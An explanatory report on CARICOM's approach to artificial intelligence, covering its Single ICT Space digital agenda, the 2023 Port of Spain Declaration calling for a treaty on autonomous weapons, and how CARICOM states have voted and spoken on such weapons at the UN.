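# CARICOM and artificial intelligence: the autonomous weapons declaration and the Caribbean digital agenda

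## What is CARICOM, and what is its plan for a shared digital space?

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) is a regional organisation of fifteen members, most of them small island states. It was founded in 1973 and works on economic integration, foreign policy, social development and security. Its members are Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Montserrat, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. Fourteen are sovereign states with seats at the United Nations. Montserrat, a British overseas territory, is a full member of CARICOM and its Premier attends summits with the prime ministers and presidents, but it has no UN seat. CARICOM's diplomats at the UN therefore speak for fourteen states, although decisions within the organisation involve fifteen governments. CARICOM also has associate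 members, whose number grew to eight when French Guiana joined in July 2026, according to the Government of Belize Press Office's *Belize Participates in the 51st Regular Meeting of the Conference* (2026).

CARICOM has taken up artificial intelligence in two largely unrelated settings. One is disarmament, where a regional conference in 2023 called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The other is the Single ICT (information and communications technology) Space, a plan to join up the members' digital rules and networks. The plan is older than the current interest in AI.

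### How CARICOM decides

CARICOM's highest body is the Conference of Heads of Government. Under the Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas, the Community's basic law, the Conference decides by the affirmative vote of all its members. Members may abstain without blocking a decision as long as three-quarters of the membership votes in favour, and a member that does not take part counts as abstaining. With fifteen members, a decision needs at least twelve votes for and none against, so any member, however small, can veto it. Below the Conference sit councils of ministers, including the Council for Trade and Economic Development (COTED), which handles technology. Ministers can normally decide by a three-quarters majority. They need unanimity only if two-thirds of the members agree that an issue is critical to a member's national well-being.

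The treaty makes both kinds of decision binding between governments. Article 240 requires each member to put a decision through its own constitutional procedures before the decision gives a company or a patient any legal right. Members undertake to do this "expeditiously", but the article sets no deadline. A legal commentary, also titled *The Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas*, contrasts this with the European Union, whose regulations can take effect for citizens without a vote in any national parliament. It describes the difference as one of the practical constraints on the pace of Caribbean integration.

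A member may opt out of a decision if the Conference consents and the opt-out does not damage the Community's fundamental objectives. The Caribbean Court of Justice (2020) gave an advisory opinion on opting out in a case about which workers may move freely between members. CARICOM's organs can also issue recommendations by a two-thirds majority. These are not binding, but a government that does not follow one must send the Secretariat a written explanation within six months.

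At the close of the July 2025 summit, Andrew Holness, Jamaica's prime minister and then CARICOM's chairman, said his colleagues had agreed that the pace of work on the single market was "just too slow", according to the Office of the Prime Minister of Jamaica. One way to avoid delay is to let willing members go first. Barbados, Belize, Dominica and St Vincent and the Grenadines opened their borders to one another's workers and residents on 1 October 2025 without waiting for the other eleven members.

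Four other bodies come up repeatedly below. The CARICOM Secretariat, in Georgetown, Guyana, is the Community's civil service. It prepares meetings, drafts proposals and follows up on decisions, but it cannot legislate. CARICOM IMPACS, the Implementation Agency for Crime and Security, coordinates security work among the members and hosted the 2023 weapons conference. A more typical task for it is the one CARICOM (2026) announced in November, when security ministers told it to coordinate an updated plan against cybercrime. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) is a separate intergovernmental body that coordinates technology policy. Some of its members belong to CARICOM but others, such as Cuba, do not, so a CTU report does not commit CARICOM to anything. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a Caribbean office in Kingston, Jamaica, that advises governments in the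 region and has produced an AI policy roadmap for them.

Whether a text is legally binding is also central to the debate over autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Those who want limits on such weapons usually ask for meaningful human control, which means that people must understand and influence the weapon enough to answer for each use of force. How much is enough remains in dispute. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, unlike a declaration or a UN General Assembly resolution. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, as it can in CARICOM's Conference.

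### The Single ICT Space

CARICOM first raised the idea of a single ICT regime in 2011, during talks on a regional digital strategy, according to the St. Lucia Star. In March 2014 the Heads of Government, meeting in St Vincent, instructed that it be put in place by 2019, and the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) led the drafting. Ministers did not finish reviewing the draft in June 2015, and it missed that July's summit. The Heads approved the CTU's *Vision and Roadmap for a CARICOM Single ICT Space* (2017) only on 16 February 2017, in Georgetown. The roadmap kept the 2019 target, which left under three years for a programme whose first fourteen months were mostly research, consultation and fundraising.

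In their roadmap, the CTU and its partner agencies define the space as "an ecosystem of regionally harmonised ICT policies, legislation, regulations, technical standards", along with shared practices, networks and services. The aim is to add a digital layer to CARICOM's single market, which is meant to let goods, services, money and people move freely. The indicative budget was US$45 million.

| Part of the plan | What it includes | US$ million |
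|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Compatible rules on data protection, e-commerce and intellectual property; telecoms laws built on one regional model; coordinated radio spectrum | 4.5 |
| Broadband | Affordable fixed and mobile access; fibre and satellite capacity; linked government networks | 10 |
| Common frameworks | Low or no roaming charges; region-wide consumer rights; an electronic payment platform; online public services | 15 |
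| Security | A shared cybersecurity policy; national teams to respond to computer incidents | 7.5 |
| Public awareness, education and skills | Training and information for citizens | 5 |
| Initial work | Gap analyses, negotiations and a detailed work programme | 3 |

The plan's list of components does not include AI or digital identity (a way for people to prove who they are online), though people now associate both with the plan. Digital identity entered the discussion later. Antigua News Room's *Regional ICT Ministers outline vision to accelerate Caribbean's digital path forward* describes ministers agreeing on a single space that would include identity checks across borders.

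COTED's ministers approved an Integrated Work Plan on 19 May 2017. The Jamaica Observer reported that drafting the plan had shown how much members differed in ICT development, and that it relied on the more advanced members to help those just starting. The roadmap had already made some allowance for these differences, since governments would reform their laws in cycles of at least three neighbouring countries. There was a precedent in the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority, through which five of the smaller members have coordinated telecoms regulation since 2000. By the time the St. Lucia Star described the plan, the completion date had moved to the end of 2022.

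The US$45 million was an estimate, and nobody had set the money aside. The roadmap made the Secretariat responsible for securing the initial funds, and the Secretariat and governments jointly responsible for financing the full programme, with private companies building out the broadband. Foreign aid has since funded some of the work. The European Union's development fund has supported the implementation of the space, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Regional Information Technology stakeholders review CARICOM Knowledge Management Web Portal and Framework* (2025), and the United States paid US$500,000 towards a regional cybersecurity strategy. Money is also a wider concern for the Community, and in February 2026 the Heads appointed four from among themselves to review how CARICOM's institutions are run and financed.

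### What a single space would change

Dickon Mitchell, Grenada's prime minister, described the plan most concretely in a 2025 speech to the region's telecoms operators, which Biometric Update covered in *Caribbean aims for a 2030 vision of shared digital ecosystem*. He imagined that by 2030 a child in Barbuda could follow lessons by satellite after a hurricane, and a nurse on St Vincent could open a Grenadian patient's records. A company in Santo Domingo (the Dominican Republic is not a CARICOM member) could sell its payment app in Trinidad and Jamaica under one set of rules.

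Suppose a Grenadian woman falls ill on a visit to St Vincent, and the nurse who admits her wants to know what medicines she takes. Her record is on a server in Grenada. Before releasing it, the Grenadian hospital has to confirm who the patient is and that the person asking is a nurse, which requires an identity scheme that both countries accept. It also needs legal permission to send health data abroad and some assurance that Vincentian law will protect the data once it arrives. The two hospitals' systems have to connect and use compatible formats. If someone steals the record in transit, the two countries' security teams need an agreed way of working together.

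The fifteen members could settle all this in pairs, but that would take 105 agreements, while a common standard would need only one. Even after a summit agreed on a standard, Grenada and St Vincent would each still have to put the necessary changes into national law under Article 240 before the hospital could send anything. This is one of the easier pairs, since both countries already belong to the Eastern Caribbean telecoms authority.

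### What exists by 2026

Mobile roaming is the best test of progress because the ministers chose it. Kaieteur News (2019) reported that in November 2019 they picked the abolition of roaming charges within CARICOM as an early benefit of the single space. In February 2022 the region's two big operators, Digicel and Cable & Wireless, signed the Declaration of St George's with CARICOM, promising to reduce the charges but not to abolish them. The operators spoke of savings of 70 to 98 per cent, depending on the service and the market, according to The Voice's *CARICOM Heads Welcome Reduction in Roaming Charges* (2022). CARICOM's heads of government agreed at the same time to set up a single regulatory space for telecoms.

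By September the effort had produced few results. In Nation News' *Regional consumers still feeling the pinch of roaming telecom charges* (2022), Carla Barnett, CARICOM's Secretary-General, attributed this to the companies striking a different deal with each member state. She said the likely answer was one regulatory mechanism for the whole region, which was "yet to be negotiated". In July 2025 the Heads were still noting the need to finalise the regulatory frameworks. In August 2026 an official quoted by the Jamaica Observer (2026) told reporters to contact him if they got a high roaming bill, and conceded that governments and regulators had more work to do. CARICOM has secured what two companies were willing to sign, but fifteen governments still need to change their rules.

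Elsewhere the output has mostly been strategies and preparatory studies. Ministers asked for a cyber-resilience strategy in 2019 and approved it on 18 June 2026, according to the CARICOM Secretariat's *Cyber Resilience Strategy 2030*. The gap analysis, which the roadmap had scheduled for the programme's first year, concluded in May 2025. That November, officials met in Trinidad to review a web portal for sharing knowledge about digital policy. This work is useful, since laws are hard to harmonise without knowing how they differ, but the roadmap placed it at the beginning. Mitchell, who leads on science and technology among the Heads, seems impatient too. In June 2026 he told the region's ICT ministers to move from policy discussions to "measurable implementation".

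### Where AI comes in

AI came up at the May 2017 meeting, when Joseph Cox, then an assistant secretary-general at the Secretariat, asked the ministers whether they were dealing with it at national and regional level, along with standards and the internet of things. The plan they approved that day was for the digital market in general, and no one explicitly linked AI to it for some years. Nigel Cassimire, the CTU's deputy head, did so in a talk to a UN meeting, *Advancing the Adoption of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024), which listed the four characteristics of the Single ICT Space and concluded that AI policy should be harmonised too. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an AI service sold across the region runs into the same differences in data protection and consumer law as the payment app.

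The Secretariat's own work on AI has been mostly educational. CARICOM's *The AI Spectrum*, a short illustrated guide for the public, explains terms such as generative AI and urges member states to train workers, strengthen cybersecurity and support local research. It proposes no rules. The guide is elementary and in places unreliable. For example, it classes Siri and Alexa as a kind of AI that it also describes as still in development.

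The Secretariat went a little further with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The two discussed a regulatory framework for AI in 2024, but the cooperation that UNDP (2025) announced the following March was about training. The Secretariat "fully endorsed" UNDP's work to build public servants' skills, and its officials joined *AI for SIDS 2.0*, a four-part online forum on the use of AI in the governments of small island states. Administrations this small probably need such training before they can regulate AI, but it does not oblige any government to do so.

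The Heads of Government have said very little about AI. At their February 2025 summit, AI came up in a side event where companies linked to a Silicon Valley venture fund presented investment opportunities, according to CARICOM's *Communique* (2025). The Heads also endorsed a Caribbean Future Skills Fund, whose purposes include digital learning.

CARICOM's leaders made their one substantive decision that July. Worried about what social media and AI-generated images could do to children and vulnerable groups, they agreed to develop a regional framework for digital safety, with associated laws, and to set up a Regional Digital Safety Commission to draft proposals. CARICOM's February *Communique* (2026) mentions AI only as a field for possible cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. Belize's summary of the July 2026 summit has no AI item, though it is one delegation's account and not the full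 record.

CARICOM's ICT ministers have gone further on AI than its leaders. *CAITF Report* (Ramlal, 2026), a set of slides for the CTU's AI task force, which published its final report in July 2026, describes CARICOM as the only comparable bloc without a collective instrument on AI as of that April. The comparison included the African Union, whose AI strategy is not binding, so a bloc did not need binding rules to count as having an instrument. In June the ICT ministers "reviewed and agreed on frameworks" for AI, digital cooperation, cybersecurity and skills (CARICOM, 2026). The announcement gives no details of the AI framework and does not make clear whether the ministers adopted it as a binding decision or as a recommendation. If it was a decision, each member still has to give it effect in national law before it creates rights or duties for anyone who builds or uses AI in the region.

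## What did the 2023 Port of Spain Declaration say about autonomous weapons, and why?

On weapons, CARICOM had a common text nearly three years before its ICT ministers agreed on a framework for AI. On 6 September 2023, at a conference in Port of Spain, the capital of Trinidad and Tobago, government delegates adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems. They called for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The text also goes by the name of the city, which invites confusion with a later document on gun trafficking, UNLIREC's *Port of Spain Declaration* (2025). (UNLIREC is the UN's disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean.)

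### How the Declaration came about

The model for the declaration came from Costa Rica, whose government held the first intergovernmental meeting of Latin American and Caribbean states on autonomous weapons in February 2023. Eleven of the 29 states from the region that attended were CARICOM members, going by the list in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023). The meeting produced the Belén Communiqué, in which 33 states committed to promoting the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty and called meaningful human control paramount.

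Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* contrasts this with two statements from the same month, one American and one Dutch, that left governments free to develop such weapons within existing law. Two Human Rights Watch staff members wrote the article, and their organization campaigns for a treaty, but the contrast is fair. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) pointed out that the communiqué set no roadmap, though it did bring in Caribbean states that had no place in the Geneva talks.

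CARICOM IMPACS, the Community's security agency, and the UN's disarmament office hosted a workshop in Port of Spain on 11 and 12 July, with funding from the European Union (CaribMagPlus, 2023). The organisers wanted more Caribbean governments to join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which few of them belonged. Michael Jones, the director of IMPACS, complained that hardly any had attended its meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014. "Our voices are not heard," he said, as quoted in Newsday's *Caricom to discuss risks of lethal autonomous weapons*. The participants also recommended that CARICOM's Heads of Government adopt their own declaration, according to *Armour takes recommendations on 'killer robots' to Cabinet* (Ramdeo, 2023).

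The September conference followed eight weeks later. IMPACS organised it with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General and two groups that campaign for a treaty: Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 non-governmental organisations. Officials from CARICOM governments and observer countries attended, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), UN agencies, academics and regional bodies such as the Caribbean Court of Justice. All five opening speakers favoured a treaty, so the event was not a debate between supporters and opponents.

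The governments differed in emphasis, as Richards (2023) shows in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"*, an article that Soka Gakkai International co-produced. Barbados was the most guarded, acknowledging that the weapons might bring "significant military advantage" before turning to the loss of human control over decisions in war. Belize urged its neighbours to help start negotiations on a treaty banning the weapons. Trinidad and Tobago warned of arbitrary and indiscriminate killing and repeated its support for binding rules.

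### Which weapons the treaty would ban

The declaration's central commitment, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), is to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and regulate all others. The banned kinds are "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems "capable of using force without meaningful human control" and systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The ICRC had been proposing a very similar scheme, and Sophie Orr, its regional director for the Americas, presented it to the conference in a speech that the ICRC published as *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2023).

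The Declaration's scheme would ban a drone that searches for people who match a sensor profile, such as adults carrying something shaped like a rifle, and fires when it finds one. However reliable the drone is, it would be banned because it applies force to persons. The word "employed" extends the ban to a weapon built to hit vehicles but used against a crowd. The scheme is less clear about vehicles with people inside. Orr wanted to ban weapons that target humans "directly", and she listed tanks and military aircraft among the acceptable targets, though both usually carry crews. The Declaration's phrase lacks that qualifier. A treaty would need one, or the ban could cover most of the weapons that the delegates meant to regulate.

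A ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and shoots it down without waiting for an order is also an autonomous weapon. It would fall under the regulations because its target is an object and its behaviour is well understood. Some governments would leave it out of a treaty altogether. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the United Nations' summary of states' views, several states argued that such defences run on deterministic algorithms and that navies and armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. Setting the same gun to fire at small, fast boats would raise different concerns, because people are on board.

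The hardest case is a weapon released over a wide area for hours to look for targets such as radar stations. It targets objects, so the ban on attacking persons does not settle whether it is banned. Whether it is unpredictable depends partly on its software and partly on what might enter the area after its release. A commander knows roughly what it will find in ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not in six hours over a populated coast, where an ambulance might park beside the radar hours after launch. Orr asked for limits on area, duration and scale, for clearly military targets with no civilians present, and for people who can step in and switch the weapon off. Many of the same requirements appear in the United Nations summary, where states list what human control should include. The Declaration's main clauses set no numerical limits, so negotiators would have to decide at what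 size or duration a regulated weapon becomes a banned one.

The drafting also leaves a gap. On a literal reading, the ban on unpredictable weapons applies only to those that can also use force without meaningful human control, so a highly predictable weapon that nobody supervises and that attacks only objects would fall under neither ban. The delegates probably did not intend to permit such a weapon without restriction, since elsewhere they resolved to support "the indispensability of meaningful human control over the use of force". They seem to have left that requirement to the regulations.

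### Crime, borders and discrimination

The clauses on crime are more distinctively Caribbean than the earlier ones, which a European government could have written in much the same way. The delegates wanted a treaty to take account of "the risks of diversion to non-state actors", meaning that weapons made for or sold to one user end up with another, such as a gang or a terrorist group. They also wanted it to consider the challenges for "internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security". CARICOM (2023) explained in its press release that international discussions had concentrated on war and on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Human rights law, which limits killing much more strictly, normally governs a police raid on a gang.

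The clause calls on negotiators only to consider these issues, and it doesn't specify whether the treaty should restrict the police themselves. A challenge to law enforcement could be a gang's drone that officers have to face or a drone that their own force has bought, and these two problems need different rules.

The delegates also asked states to acknowledge "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of a person to data on which a machine acts, and to address discrimination by race, nationality, religion, age and other status. Human Rights Watch (2023) had explained at the Costa Rican conference how autonomous weapons could discriminate. AI in other fields has shown unintended bias, and a weapon's users could also discriminate deliberately, by programming it to look for a particular skin colour, or for beards as a sign of young men of military age.

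The members agreed to keep a unified stance in every relevant forum and to work with IMPACS on a common position. They encouraged work in the UN General Assembly and other "inclusive" forums, a change from July, when the organisers were recruiting for the CCW. They also asked international organisations, companies and universities for money, technical help and training so that CARICOM states could "meaningfully engage" in the talks. A unified stance lets one diplomat speak for all fourteen states, but that diplomat still needs support from someone who understands the technical drafts.

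### Would a treaty keep these weapons from gangs?

Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, made the security argument most fully. In his address to the conference, which he published in shortened form as *Caribbean, let's ban lethal autonomous weapons* (2023), he called the weapons "a clear and present danger". He imagined criminals sending a drone with facial recognition to kill a judge, a politician or a police officer, or attacking power plants, ports and water supplies. The region's borders are open sea, which makes small, high-tech weapons hard to intercept. Governments would need counter-terrorism units and better intelligence networks, which he thought they could not afford.

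The part of this argument about guns is well supported. In April 2023 the Heads of Government declared a "War on Guns" and blamed illegal exports from the United States (St Kitts and Nevis information service, *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns*, 2023). Ramdeo reported that Trinidad and Tobago alone had recorded more than 300 murders by mid-July. That October a Jamaican diplomat told the UN on CARICOM's behalf that illegal firearms are involved in most of the region's homicides, although the region neither makes guns nor imports them in large numbers (United Nations, *First Committee 18th meeting*, 2023).

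The step from guns to autonomous weapons is conjecture. Sanders cited no case of a Caribbean gang using an autonomous weapon. He pointed to television coverage of the war in Ukraine, but footage of a drone strike rarely shows whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Orr gave a better reason to expect such weapons to spread, saying that many of today's remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous "just with a software update".

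Even if the danger is real, a treaty binds only the states that join it. It could help indirectly, since there would be fewer of these weapons to steal or resell if armies bought fewer, and it could oblige its parties to control exports, guard their stocks and prosecute traffickers. CARICOM's experience with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is not very encouraging. Ten years after that treaty opened for signature, Brian Wallace, Jamaica's ambassador to the UN, spoke for CARICOM in the *First Committee General Debate* (2023). He called the treaty "a vital instrument" but also described regional violence as an epidemic. The United States, the source of many of the region's guns, has never ratified the Arms Trade Treaty. It has also resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, as have Russia and India.

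Home-made weapons are another difficulty, because a treaty that dealt only with armies and their suppliers would do little about them. CARICOM already complains of 3D-printed firearms and of "ghost guns", which people assemble privately and the police cannot trace. If making a weapon autonomous mostly takes software, a gang might adapt a commercial drone and never need a diverted military one.

Three of Sanders's four proposals concerned domestic law: a ban on importing autonomous weapons, heavy fines and prison terms for breaching it, and still harsher sentences for using one. The fourth was that every Caribbean leader should call for a treaty at the UN. An import ban would depend on the same coast guards and customs officers who already struggle to stop guns, but it would at least let the police charge someone before an attack. For dealing with gangs, the case for national laws is therefore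 stronger than the case for a treaty.

Orr made the better argument for a treaty, and it hardly depends on gangs. Armies are acquiring weapons whose effects their users may not be able to control, and civilians will suffer for it. Countries that will probably never build such weapons can still help make them unacceptable. Orr reminded the delegates that every CARICOM member state had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and argued that Caribbean states had "an important role to play" again.

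### Are autonomous weapons more precise?

Sanders acknowledged that governments investing in these weapons say the weapons can reduce casualties and strike more precisely. This argument has some merit, because a machine does not panic or tire, and a weapon that corrects its own aim may miss less often.

The usual reply is that a weapon can hit its chosen target accurately and still have chosen the wrong one. A drone might strike a man who is surrendering, or a farmer carrying a shotgun. Orr told the conference that it was hard to think of realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. That judgement depends on what machines can recognise, so better software could weaken it. In July, Reginald Armour, then Trinidad and Tobago's Attorney General, gave the example of a child who runs into the line of fire when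 no human is there to hold back the shot. Better software could weaken this objection too, since an engineer would answer that the system should learn to recognise children.

Orr's ethical objection was that a machine's calculation should not replace a human decision to kill, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Precision is not clearly an advantage for the Caribbean, since Sanders feared a drone that could reliably kill a judge its owner had chosen. The argument for precision is most convincing for defences against missiles and other objects, and the Declaration's scheme would leave such defences legal, subject to regulation.

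### Status and follow-up

The Declaration is a political statement that does not bind any government. Richards writes that "conference delegates" adopted it, while Wallace told the UN a month later that "States adopted" it. Both can be right, because the delegates represented states. The text is neither a Community decision nor a formal recommendation, because a conference hosted by IMPACS is not one of the organs that can take decisions under CARICOM's founding treaty.

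Participants in the July workshop wanted the Heads of Government to adopt the declaration, as they had adopted the one on guns. There is no known endorsement by the Heads or by CARICOM's foreign ministers. The closest equivalent is Wallace's speech, in which he announced that all fourteen members with UN seats were joining the effort to negotiate a treaty. That makes the Declaration's aim CARICOM's stated foreign policy, though a member could still abandon it without breaching the founding treaty or having to explain itself to the Secretariat.

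Published quotations from the declaration differ on how strongly the delegates called for a treaty. CARICOM quotes the phrase "urgent pursuit" of a treaty, while Stop Killer Robots and Richards both quote a resolution to "encourage the pursuit" of one, with no mention of urgency. Their longer quotation is probably the better guide to what the delegates resolved. Both phrases may be genuine, though, because the declaration seems to make some points twice. One published version of the passage on diversion names criminals, for example, and another names "non-state armed groups". The difference matters little, because neither wording sets a date and the states commit themselves in a separate clause to work towards negotiations.

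Trinidad and Tobago was considering legislation on autonomous weapons, but no bill seems to have followed. Armour told Ramdeo in July 2023 that he would take recommendations to the Cabinet, which "may or may not accept" them, and that the Law Reform Commission would then have to develop a policy before anyone drafted a law. His party lost power in the April 2025 election.

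## How have CARICOM states voted and spoken on autonomous weapons at the UN?

CARICOM governments can press for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York and at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. Each of the fourteen has a vote in the Assembly, which can pass non-binding resolutions by majority. The CCW's parties can write binding law, but only by consensus. No CARICOM government is known to have voted against or abstained on any of the Assembly's resolutions on these weapons. However, the latest resolutions call for the CCW's parties to do the negotiating, and most CARICOM states are not parties.

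### Who has a seat in Geneva

Michael Jones of IMPACS counted four CARICOM states in the CCW in 2023: Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. The convention had 128 members in early 2026, hardly more than in 2023, so most CARICOM states must still be outside it.

Non-members may attend meetings of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons as observers, who can comment on a draft but cannot help adopt or block it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January 2026 at which the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took observers through changes to its draft text. Some governments would limit observers' involvement further. Iran's delegate told the UN in 2023 that the group should concentrate on the convention's own members.

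Any CARICOM government could join the convention if it accepted at least two of the existing protocols. Barbados would then have the same veto as Russia. But a veto is most useful for blocking a treaty, and CARICOM wants one. The region can apply pressure better at the General Assembly in New York, where its fourteen votes are about 7 per cent of the total and no single opponent can veto the outcome.

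### What the Assembly has asked for

Draft resolutions on disarmament go to the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then to the full Assembly (the plenary). Austria submitted the first draft on autonomous weapons in October 2023. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, which gave states outside the CCW a way to be heard. Argentina's delegate welcomed it partly for that reason.

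Russia voted against. Its delegate argued that the sponsors meant to undermine the Geneva expert group, which he called "the only and best forum" for the subject, and said all the key states working on the technology take part in it. According to the official record, UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), he also rejected any new treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States voted in favour but shared some of Russia's reservations. Its delegate opposed any "parallel process" outside the CCW and said it was too early to negotiate a treaty. She wanted governments to clarify first how existing law applies, as the United States and six allies had proposed that March.

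One paragraph in the draft's preamble acknowledged regional events on autonomous weapons. This was of some interest to CARICOM because the Port of Spain conference had taken place eight weeks before the committee's vote. Iran objected that regional events did not belong in a global document, and Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea voted to delete the paragraph. The committee kept it by 147 votes to 4, with eleven CARICOM states in the majority.

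In 2024 the Assembly went further and called informal consultations in New York for 2025, open to every UN member. Since then it has turned back to the CCW talks in Geneva. The 2025 resolution urged CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiating one, and the 2026 draft calls on them to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the First Committee approved that draft on 29 October.

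The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Plenary | CARICOM votes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A UN report on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Committee: 11 yes; Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada absent |
| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Grenada absent in committee, yes in plenary |
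| 80/57 (2025) | Finish the elements of an instrument in the CCW | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No known vote against |
| Draft (2026) | Start negotiations in the CCW | 163–5–9 | No vote reported by early December | None against in committee |

The plenary voted on the 2025 text on 1 December that year, so it will probably vote on the 2026 draft soon. The draft will almost certainly pass.

Support has stayed at roughly the same level for four years, but the opposition has changed. India voted no in the committee in 2023 and was not among the opponents in 2026. The United States joined the opponents in 2026, voting no with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The American shift matters more than the vote totals because the CCW, unlike the General Assembly, needs American consent.

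### Yes votes and empty seats

Eleven CARICOM states voted for the draft in committee on 1 November 2023: the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. The other three (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada) did not vote. Their absence was almost certainly not a comment on the draft, since they also missed that morning's votes on cluster munitions, landmines and the Arms Trade Treaty, which CARICOM firmly supports.

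Haiti's delegate seems to have arrived partway through the voting. Haiti missed the morning's early votes and later told the UN secretariat that it would have voted yes on cluster munitions and the Arms Trade Treaty. It also missed the first two of eleven separate votes on paragraphs of the autonomous weapons draft, then voted for all the rest.

Two years later the pattern was similar. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows no votes by Dominica or Grenada on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East or on an arms race in outer space. Haiti and St Vincent voted on the Middle East zone on 31 October but missed the outer space vote on 4 November. The whole explanation is probably that small missions have to cover many committees with a few diplomats. Grenada voted yes in the 2024 plenary after missing the committee vote,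 which is consistent with this explanation.

Three missing votes do not change the result when majorities are this large, but they would matter in a close vote, such as one on starting treaty negotiations in New York, which some of the present majority might not support. It is also a little awkward that Grenada and Antigua and Barbuda, two of the three states absent in 2023, were half of the CARICOM states in the CCW.

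Guyana may have sponsored the 2025 resolution. The United Nations library's entry lists it among the additional sponsors, but the same list includes Russia, which opposed the 2023 resolution and later the 2026 draft, so the list may belong to a different text. Guyana has also raised the subject in its own name. Cole, in *EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES POSE NEW THREATS TO GLOBAL SECURITY, SAYS GUYANA AT UN*, reports a First Committee speech in which Neishanta Benn, of Guyana's UN mission, listed autonomous weapons with AI and hypersonic missiles among the technologies changing warfare.

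### What CARICOM has said jointly

When Wallace announced the Port of Spain Declaration to the First Committee in October 2023, he acknowledged the CCW's "important work" but said that governments needed to broaden the discussion to make it inclusive enough to produce a treaty. He was implying that the CCW talks in Geneva left out most of the states he was speaking for.

CARICOM's delegates invoked the Declaration again in their 2025 *General Debate of the First Committee* statement, saying that the region "strongly supports" a legally binding instrument. They described the Declaration in milder terms than the original. They said it affirmed that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control and comply with humanitarian law, but did not mention its call to ban weapons that target people. They also did not say where governments should negotiate the instrument.

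The reasons had changed too. Wallace had warned that the weapons might reach gangs and terrorists. In 2025 the delegates described the Caribbean as "far from the battlefields where such systems may first be deployed" and argued that small states are harmed when international law erodes because they depend on it. They also worried that armies were already setting norms on the use of force by adopting AI in weapons and in systems that advise commanders, before governments had agreed on specific rules.

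Kenrick Williams of Belize mentioned autonomous systems only once when he delivered CARICOM's First Committee statement on disarmament machinery, the UN bodies that deal with disarmament, on 28 October 2025. He listed them with AI, cyber capabilities and space technology, and did not refer to the Declaration. Yet much of what he said was relevant to the dispute over venue. He called the paralysis of the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, "deeply troubling", and asked for more money for programmes that help small states take part in disarmament work.

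As far as the record shows, CARICOM has kept the Port of Spain promise of a unified stance on substance. It has supported a binding treaty in its joint speeches, and no member has publicly dissented. Unity has been fairly easy to maintain, since more than 150 states vote the same way each year and no CARICOM government has had to give anything up to join them. Deciding whether to negotiate outside the CCW would be harder, and CARICOM has said little about that since Wallace's speech.

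### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Since 2023 their expert group had been instructed to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This let diplomats discuss rules while they disagreed about whether they should be binding. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted a set of elements on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

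Support for moving on to negotiations was growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number was above 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged the conference by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

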